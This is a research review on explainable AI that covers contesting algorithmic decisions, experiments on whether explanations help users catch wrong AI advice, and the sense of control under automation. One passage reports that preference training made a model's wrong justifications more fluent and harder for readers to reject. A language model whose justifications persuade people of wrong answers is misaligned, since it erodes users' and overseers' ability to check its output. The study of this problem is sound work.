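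Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which an explanation need only trigger a review, not overturn the decision. The applicant who needed to ask for 38 more would surely deserve a review, so the two papers are compatible on this point. But most prediction models make errors on some case similar to most people's, so if every oddity led to a review, a deployer might have to review nearly every refusal.

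### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a deployer's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision: wrong input data, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

Wrong data is the simplest case. Suppose that both late payments in the loan applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name. Without them the score is 12, which reaches the threshold, so the refusal was wrong under the lender's own formula. An applicant who followed the advice to earn 38 would eventually get the loan with a score of 19 − 4 − 3 = 12, but would not learn from that advice that the refusal had been wrong, that the false entries were still on file, or that the true score was now 16.

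A data error does not always change the result. If only one of the late payments were false, the corrected score would be 10 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore argue that people should be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of corrected inputs. Their argument assumes that the model is sound, which a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute.

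Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion with the case of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. The records might be out of date or contain a clerk's mistake. A counterfactual that gave the required debt-to-income ratio would alert her, since she could work out that she already met it. But clerical errors are random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals can reliably pick the one that exposes the error. The bank could instead show Aisha her record and ask if it is right. This is cheaper than generating explanations and would also have helped the loan applicant.

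The second kind of evidence comes from arbitrary choices in training a model, such as the random numbers that the process starts from. Developers who make these choices differently get models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Either way, at least 40 percent of them are wrong about this applicant. In general,

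P(a model is wrong about this person) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

where the probabilities are over the models that the lender's training process could have produced.

Disagreement among models is weaker evidence of an error than a wrong record. It shows that the process is unreliable for this person, but the refusal may still be correct, because the 40 approving models may be wrong. It would justify a human review or a fresh look at the file more clearly than an automatic approval. Agreement among the models would not prove that a refusal was correct either, since models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that it is expensive to train many models that all meet the required fairness standards.

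The third kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts outside the model's inputs. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history. The flag may have been reasonable based on the text alone, but the new facts change the answer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of additional facts will not make more mistakes on average. In practice, deployers have no model that can weigh whatever a person might submit, so someone has to read the material, and the person who submitted it has to argue that it matters.

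An explanation can help people see which facts to raise when they challenge a decision. In another of Huang and Grote's cases, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation helps him see why his diagnosis matters, but only because he already knows how thalassemia affects iron levels.

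Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to express a point of view already includes a right to submit new facts, and that its right to an explanation could cover test access to the model and information about conflicting predictions. Their reading goes well beyond what the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### Letting people test the model

Someone like Kenji, the rejected job applicant, needs to know whether race changed the result, and the employer has little reason to volunteer that. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people ask the model their own "what if" questions several times.

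A model that rejects an applicant might still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking one characteristic at a time would miss this, but the number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added. With ten suspect yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to change.

Unlimited questions would also let people reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data, so Huang and Grote accept a limit. People then have to choose their questions carefully, and they may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their own life but not which habit is causing the pain. Caseworkers with legal and statistical knowledge could guide them, as a doctor does. This makes the proposal considerably more expensive than sending a single counterfactual, and Huang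 and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable. They also note that people who understand a model can tailor their applications to it, which is easier for people who are already well off.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar but more detailed proposal as part of its argument for "evidentiary rights". Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to test the version of the system that made it. They could run up to 50 queries and would see scores but not the model's internals. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would cover the usual protected characteristics.

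Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant. A hiring system scores her at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs for an interview. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The result would not automatically reverse the rejection, but it would give her grounds to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical grounds for challenging a decision, and by their logic Maria's test shows only that at least one of two scores may be inaccurate. But if the employer is not allowed to count her age, she does not need to prove that her score was inaccurate. The test is evidence against the employer even if older applicants really do leave the job sooner. Repeated testing is therefore more useful for challenging discrimination than for challenging ordinary prediction errors.

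A dishonest company could make its system behave well whenever it detected a test, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by public agencies, and logs that show whether the system processes test queries differently. People could also disagree about which changes should not affect the decision. An employer might have a good reason to prefer "25 years' experience" to "extensive experience". Stewart would leave that judgment to the person who decides the appeal.

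### Evidence from 168 disputes

Stewart also examined how challenges to algorithmic decisions have turned out, using a sample of 168 legal and regulatory disputes from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. The sample includes cases about jobs, housing, credit, healthcare and public benefits.

Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, the success rate was 94 percent both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. All four people who received detailed explanations but had no access to evidence lost.

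The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could examine how the tutoring company iTutorGroup had treated many applicants, and it showed that the company's hiring software rejected older ones. The company settled for $365,000. By contrast, Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not check the risk score that a court considered when sentencing him, and in 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score.

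These numbers do not show that access to evidence wins cases, because lawyers turn down clients whose claims they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases. Stewart acknowledges this and presents the results as a description of where challenges fail. Stewart also did all the coding alone, and in borderline cases counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so people with better arguments were more likely to count as having access. The totals also differ slightly between the comparison by access and the comparison by explanation quality.

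Six cases against online platforms failed even though the claimants had examined the algorithms in detail, because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The only challenge that succeeded without access to the algorithm was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

Stewart's taxonomy of failures helps show why better explanations alone may change little. An explanation requirement addresses only the first failure, in which a person receives no reasons. Other people may receive reasons they cannot verify, have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or face a reviewer who applies no clear standard. Even if they win, the record may go uncorrected.

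All of the disputes involve people who had already started a formal challenge or had someone start one for them. To measure how well explanation rights work, researchers would need to know how many people a deployer refused, how many of them asked for an explanation, how many then sought a review, and how many decisions changed. Deployers and regulators do not appear to publish these figures. CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet shows that a person can win the right to an explanation after years in court, but it does not show how many others gave up.

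### Reasons that people can argue with

People with a right of appeal still need to understand the decision they are appealing. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that feature attributions and model weights rarely help them do so. A consumer who learns that their age contributed 40 percent to a rejection does not learn whether the bank was allowed to consider age or why it did. In earlier studies that Górski cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret such explanations, which looked nothing like the facts and arguments they normally work with.

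Górski proposes "justifiable AI" instead. Like Babic and colleagues, he separates how someone arrives at a conclusion from how they defend it. A judge who relies on an expert still has to give reasons and cannot merely report that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts and the relevant law and contract terms, and argue from them to its decision. He reads the EU's Consumer Credit Directive as requiring this, but its rules have applied only since November 2026, so courts have had little chance to rule on his interpretation.

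A justification of this kind might show the loan applicant the dates and creditors of the two late payments, and explain that the lender treats recent missed payments as a sign of financial difficulty. The applicant would see at once that the payments were someone else's. They could also argue that a missed payment during a hospital stay is not a sign of financial difficulty.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know the system's purpose and how the deployer uses it, as well as how it processes inputs. Under either proposal, a bank could still write a persuasive justification for a decision its software reached on other grounds. The specific facts in a letter are a partial safeguard because the applicant can check them.

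Refusal letters could also be designed to help people appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that government agencies use AI to write notices that tell each person what evidence they would need to win an appeal. Agencies can already do some of this with templates, but AI would make it far cheaper. Arunkumar V's results are a reason for caution, since a model that names only one missing document when three are missing would lead people to file appeals they are bound to lose.

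### Explanations and the decision to appeal

An explanation may also make people less willing to appeal. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. Participants then answered on seven-point scales.

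| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers interpret the results to mean that explanations make people feel the process is fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the statistical relationship between explanations and trust. On this view the fall in appeals is welcome, because people who understand a ruling and think the court took them seriously can accept it, and courts hear fewer hopeless appeals.

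The other interpretation is that explanations discourage people from making appeals they should make. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn that explanations can make a decision more acceptable without giving people anything they can use. Participants in the Dublin experiment could not tell whether the imagined ruling was right, so their trust could not have come from checking it. Even a general explanation of how the AI worked lowered their intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation.

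The averages fit both interpretations. Suppose a court makes 100 rulings, 20 of them wrong, and without explanations half of the losing parties appeal, whether the ruling was wrong or correct. That gives 10 appeals against wrong rulings and 40 against correct ones. If explanations help people recognise mistakes, there might be 16 appeals against wrong rulings and 14 against correct ones. If explanations merely reassure everyone, there might be 6 and 24. The total falls from 50 to 30 either way, but the court corrects more of its mistakes in the first case and fewer in the second.

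An experiment could separate the two by varying both whether the decision is correct and whether people receive an explanation. The researchers would put a mistake in half of the cases, such as a wrong date that decides the outcome, and compare how explanations affect appeals against correct and incorrect decisions. The results would be more informative if participants had something real at stake instead of responding to imagined decisions. For example, they could earn money on a task that software grades, and pay a small fee to appeal their grade.

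Such an experiment would also need an empty explanation for comparison. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) included one in a study of 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about three decisions by public authorities, including one on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister. Some saw only the result. Others also saw the empty explanation, which said that the authority had followed "applicable regulations". The remaining groups saw the general rule, either alone or with reasons specific to the case. Half of the participants read that a person had made the decision, and half read that it was automated.

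Henning and Langenbach found that case-specific reasons made decisions seem fairer than abstract reasons or none, and narrowed or closed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. This suggests that people respond to the content of an explanation and not only to the courtesy of receiving one. But a specific reason can be false, and the researchers measured how fair the decisions seemed, not whether people noticed bad ones.

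To test whether fuller explanations help people challenge mistaken decisions, a court or benefits office could randomly choose who receives one. Besides counting successful appeals, it would also have to review a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed, because the count would miss valid appeals that people never made. It could then compare how many mistakes remained in each group.

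## Whether explanations help users judge AI advice

The employee handling a file could catch many wrong decisions before they reach the applicant. In the loan example, the software recommends refusing the applicant and lists the two late payments as the main reason. A loan officer reads this, checks the payment records, sees that both payments belong to someone else with the same name, and approves the loan.

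Explanations work this way only if the officer reads the reason, understands it, can check it against other information, and is willing to overrule the software. If the officer cannot see the payment records, the explanation only gives them a plausible reason to agree. The same explanation can therefore expose a mistake or make it more convincing, depending on what the officer can check.

### Accuracy, overreliance and trust

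Researchers who compare people's decisions with and without explanations may measure accuracy (the share of final decisions that are right) or overreliance on wrong advice. Many also ask people how much they trust the system. Explanations can raise trust in the system and agreement with its advice without improving accuracy if people follow more of both the right and the wrong advice.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answers after seeing advice from a system that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore explanations, including feature attributions and counterfactuals, through a dashboard or one of three chat assistants.

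Participants agreed with the system in 74 percent of decisions without explanations and in 85 to 89 percent with them. Accuracy was 62 percent without explanations and 63 to 67 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Every group did worse than the system would have done alone.

If the system was right on seven of the ten applications, the averages imply that people without explanations followed about 76 percent of its correct advice and 70 percent of its wrong advice. People who could question a chat assistant built on GPT-4 followed about 87 percent of the correct advice and 93 percent of the wrong advice. They also spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations.

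He and colleagues looked separately at cases where a participant first decided correctly and then received conflicting advice from the system. Participants kept their correct answer 57 percent of the time without explanations, 29 percent with the dashboard, and 11 percent with the GPT-4 assistant.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as whether a review was genuine.

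Haag reports the results as effect sizes because the experiments used different tasks and scoring. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means that one group scored 5 percentage points higher on average.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
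|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 points |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who gets AI advice with an explanation does better than about 70 percent of people with no help, but better than only 54 percent of people who get advice without an explanation. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments (with 4,589 and 7,706 participants, respectively), so the difference between them is only approximate. Still, explanations evidently add very little to the benefit of the advice itself.

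Even the small gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment for flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or dropping many participants from the analysis. The effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07, which is compatible with no effect.

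The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The gaps between them could be due to chance, so a regulator could not use these results to choose a format.

Haag argues that the effect depends heavily on the task and how well the explanation suits it. But most of the variation between experiments comes from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent. This suggests that the usual explanation methods helped little on most of the tasks researchers have tried, though a method that makes errors easy to see could still do better. The analysis covers only accuracy, so it cannot show whether explanations increased overreliance.

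### Trust and confidence

Supporters often promise that explanations will increase trust in AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their results.

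A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better. Atf and Lewis point out that trust is a user's belief about a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Anyone who learned from LIME that the newsgroup program relied on words such as "Posting" should have trusted it less. Good explanations would raise trust in reliable systems and lower it in unreliable ones, so their average effect on trust across all systems could be close to zero.

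People's confidence in their own decisions is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

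### Felt responsibility

Explanations might also change how responsible people feel for a decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI's judgement, and about half of them also saw a SHAP feature attribution. The AI was normally right 98 percent of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. They counted how often participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

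Matschak and colleagues expected explanations to have opposing effects. Someone who can see how the AI reached its judgement is better able to notice a flaw and reject the advice. But an explanation may also make the AI seem more competent and more like the one making the decision. Earlier research on accountability found that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. If they feel the AI is responsible for the result, they have less reason to check its advice.

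The results fit this account. In the researchers' statistical model, among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent were less likely to give up right answers (−0.255). But participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were linked to giving up more right answers (+0.211 through trust and +0.217 through responsibility). The three figures sum to +0.173, so greater perceived transparency went with slightly more overreliance.

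These figures do not show that the explanations caused overreliance. The researchers randomly chose who saw explanations, but the figures are based on how transparent each participant said the AI was. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, too small to rule out chance in a sample of 200. Participants also answered the questions about transparency, trust and responsibility after finishing the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it so often.

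If the effect is real, it matters most where the user remains accountable. A doctor who feels that the software made the diagnosis may check it less carefully, but the hospital and the courts can still hold the doctor responsible.

### Explanations from language models

A language model's argument for its answer could help a user supervise the model even if the argument does not reflect how the model reached that answer, as long as the user can tell a good argument from a bad one.

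*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. Depending on the question, participants saw Theta's answer alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

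| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after an explanation. When the answer was right and came without sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71.4 to 28.2 percent. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants accepted wrong answers so readily even without explanations. The percentages would probably differ for ordinary questions.

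Palod and colleagues assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five groups and gave them science and mathematics problems they mostly could not solve. The AI was again right half the time.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
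| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but the figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw it accepted more of both right and wrong answers, though their accuracy also rose.

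Arguments for and against the AI's answer look like the most promising kind of explanation, because people who saw them accepted about seven fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants were also poor at judging which explanation described the AI's process. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the reasoning the AI had produced as helpful for this purpose in 56.5 percent of cases.

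The best result for explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 percent. Explanations written by human experts raised the score only to 55.5 percent, and showing the AI's probability for each option did not raise it.

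Students did better with explanations both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They agreed with 89.2 percent of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5 percent without explanations. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, up from 27.5 percent, but still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 percent (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5), compared with 60 percent for the AI alone. With only 20 students in each group, the true gain from explanations could be much smaller or larger than the 24 points observed.

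### Reasons that users can check

Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on visual puzzles with 100 other students, 20 in each of five groups. The students' pay and the AI's accuracy were the same as in the LSAT experiment. Students without AI help scored 24.6 percent and those with it scored 53.5 to 60.5 percent, but explanations made no significant difference.

One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A student can check each step of a written argument against the text and notice where it goes wrong. A student checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate words into shapes and positions. However, the puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

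The idea that users need reasons they can check also helps explain the weak results for feature attributions. An attribution can accurately describe a model that is wrong. The loan officer can check whether the late payments are on the right file, but cannot tell from the attribution whether each one should take off two points. To judge that, the officer would need to know how often people with late payments repay their loans. The car experiment had the same limitation, because knowing that the AI gave weight to a car's mileage does not show whether that weight was right.

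Some of the explanations in Kim and colleagues' study contained contradictions that anyone could spot. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Such contradictions made people more careful, but they still accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones.

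More accurate models may not make their remaining errors easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. The researchers mainly used other AI models as readers, after checking that these roughly agreed with human judgements. The most accurate models' justifications tended to help readers least, mainly when the answers were wrong.

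Developers often train models to produce the responses that people prefer, which may contribute to this. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the AI readers had accepted before seeing a justification. After reading one small model's justifications, the readers rejected 72 percent of these answers. After the model had gone through preference training, the figure fell to 60 percent. The researchers suspect that the training made wrong justifications more fluent and removed clues to the errors.

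They also tried to make justifications easier to check. Changing the style did not help, nor did stating how confident the model was. Generating several solutions to the same problem and pointing out where they conflicted helped with mathematics, and adding results from an outside fact-check helped with factual questions. Both methods give readers information that the original justification lacked, as Kim and colleagues' sources did.

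### Difficulty, effort and pay

People who can already judge an answer have little to gain from an explanation. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw a justification, a difference of about four judgements in 150.

Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided their results by how well participants said they knew each problem. Those who said they knew how to solve it were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Those who said they could not solve it were right 46.7 percent of the time without an explanation and 51.2 to 58.9 percent with one. Explanations may therefore be most useful to people who can follow an argument they could not have produced themselves.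 These subgroups were small, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Explanations also help only if people read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, with advice from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In 44.8 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of participants missed it.

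That test exaggerates the problem, as Spillner and colleagues acknowledge. They put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what participants had already chosen, so participants had little reason to read on. Participants generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer. Reading less when the AI agrees saves time, but people who do so would miss any mistake they share with the AI.

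Pay could affect how carefully people read. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers, whereas Palod and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues paid for each correct answer and found larger gains from explanations. Pay cannot be the only reason, because Cohen and colleagues paid the same rate for the visual puzzles and found no gain. None of these researchers compared different rates of pay on the same task, so the size of any effect of pay is unknown. Supervising users at work have other incentives, such as a daily target for files processed or the risk of blame for overruling the software.

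### Making users think first

Interface designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A common method is to ask users to record their own decision before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that compared this design and two similar ones with ordinary explanations. The three designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less.

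Deciding first does not reliably protect people from bad advice. In a study by He and colleagues, every participant decided alone before seeing the AI's advice, yet people with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. One chat assistant also told participants to compare the AI's reasons with the three factors they had considered most important. Participants using it kept 26 percent of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, which was no better than the groups using the dashboard or the ordinary chat assistant.

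Making a decision before seeing AI advice may have little effect if the person has no firm basis for it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 students, those who were least confident in their first answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for the most confident. Confidence makes people more likely to keep their first answer, which helps only if that answer is right.

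Matschak and colleagues propose asking users to explain in writing why they are changing their first judgement, and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. These measures directly address users' sense of responsibility, but the researchers did not test them. Written explanations would take time, and staff could learn to paste in the AI's own reasons.

### When the AI is usually right

The AI in these experiments made many mistakes because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. A system in everyday use may be right far more often, which makes its advice harder for a person to improve on.

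On the LSAT questions, students who saw explanations agreed with 89.2 percent of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. If they did the same with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score 0.9 × 89.2 + 0.1 × 47.5 = 85 percent, less than the 90 percent they would get by accepting every answer. At these rates, they would do better than the AI only if it were right less than about 81 percent of the time.

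People would probably reject less advice from a better system, so the real threshold could be higher. But they might also check less carefully, like the recruiters who put in less effort when their AI was more accurate. There are also reasons besides overall accuracy to have a person check decisions. A lender might accept a few more ordinary mistakes if its staff caught most of the discriminatory refusals.

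Cohen and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases where the AI is uncertain. They recalculated one puzzle group's results as if the AI's answer had stood whenever the AI gave one option a much higher probability than the next most likely one. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. They did not test this with new participants, and the approach depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, however, the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

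A deployer can test how well its staff supervise an AI system by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work, including some where the system's advice is wrong. If only half of the staff see explanations, the deployer can compare how many errors each group catches and how much good advice each group rejects.

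## Explanations and the feeling of being in control

Some researchers hope that explanations can restore the sense of agency, or feeling of control, in people who supervise automated systems. For example, a loan officer who only watches software refuse applicants might feel involved if the screen describes each refusal before it happens. Unlike an officer who overrules a mistaken refusal, this officer does not change the result.

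### Ratings and time judgements

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate how much control they felt, for instance from 1 to 7. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in their review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

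Intentional binding is a less direct measure. When people deliberately press a key and a tone follows, they tend to underestimate the gap between the two. The effect disappears if the movement is involuntary. In the original procedure, participants watch a rotating clock hand and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Researchers compare trials in which the press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later with trials in which the press or the tone occurs alone. A quicker method is to ask participants to estimate the gap. If the true gap is 750 milliseconds and someone estimates 600, the binding is −150 milliseconds. Researchers usually interpret a more negative figure as a stronger sense of agency.

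Ratings of control and binding can give different results. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, analysed results from 47 people who played a simple game. A participant pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. The participant chose the direction by pressing an arrow key, or pressed the space bar to have the computer choose at random. Participants mostly rated themselves as the cause of the movement when they had picked a winning direction, and mostly not when the computer had picked. Binding occurred between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the movement. It did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so in this game ratings were the better guide to who had made the choice.

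### The autopilot experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how automation affects both measures. Their 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying. They supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading whenever another aircraft appeared on its path. The researchers compared four levels of automation:

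| Level | Choosing the heading | Entering it | Pressing the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | System | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | System | System | Participant |
| 4 | System | System | System |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. It appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

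With each increase in automation, participants' estimates of the delay became longer and their ratings fell. At the first three levels, they pressed the same button and waited for the same message, so the press cannot explain the differences between those levels. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and preparing an action contribute to the feeling of control. The fourth level is harder to compare with the others because participants did not press anything and had to judge the delay from a light and a sound.

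The two measures were strongly correlated within individuals, with an average correlation of −0.84. However, each person's correlation is based on only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily across those levels will be strongly correlated. Automation also had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay.

Automation can also strengthen the feeling of control. Wen and colleagues describe a game in which participants steered a dot that responded after a delay, which made the task very difficult. They felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out all of them. Another group of researchers found the same effect when participants knew about the help. People seem to treat success as a sign of control, even if they succeed because the computer ignored some of their commands.

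### Announcing an action and showing confidence

Automation may weaken the feeling of being in control partly because operators cannot predict what the system will do. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with an aircraft supervision task in which messages told participants what the system was about to do. The messages improved participants' performance and their acceptance of the system. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of this research, reports that the messages also increased participants' sense of control.

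*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) describes another experiment, an obstacle avoidance task in which participants sometimes chose the direction and sometimes had to follow the system. When participants could see the system's confidence in its choice, they had a stronger sense of agency, felt surer of the decision and performed better.

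A follow-up study, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), produced more complicated results. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34, each of whom completed 432 trials. A cloud of dots drifted left or right, and the participant pressed an arrow key to avoid it. A sound followed, and the participant estimated the delay between the key press and the sound. On some trials, participants chose the direction themselves, and on others they had to press the key the system had selected. The system showed its confidence in each direction on half of the trials. The researchers also varied whether the system was less accurate than the average participant, about as accurate or more accurate.

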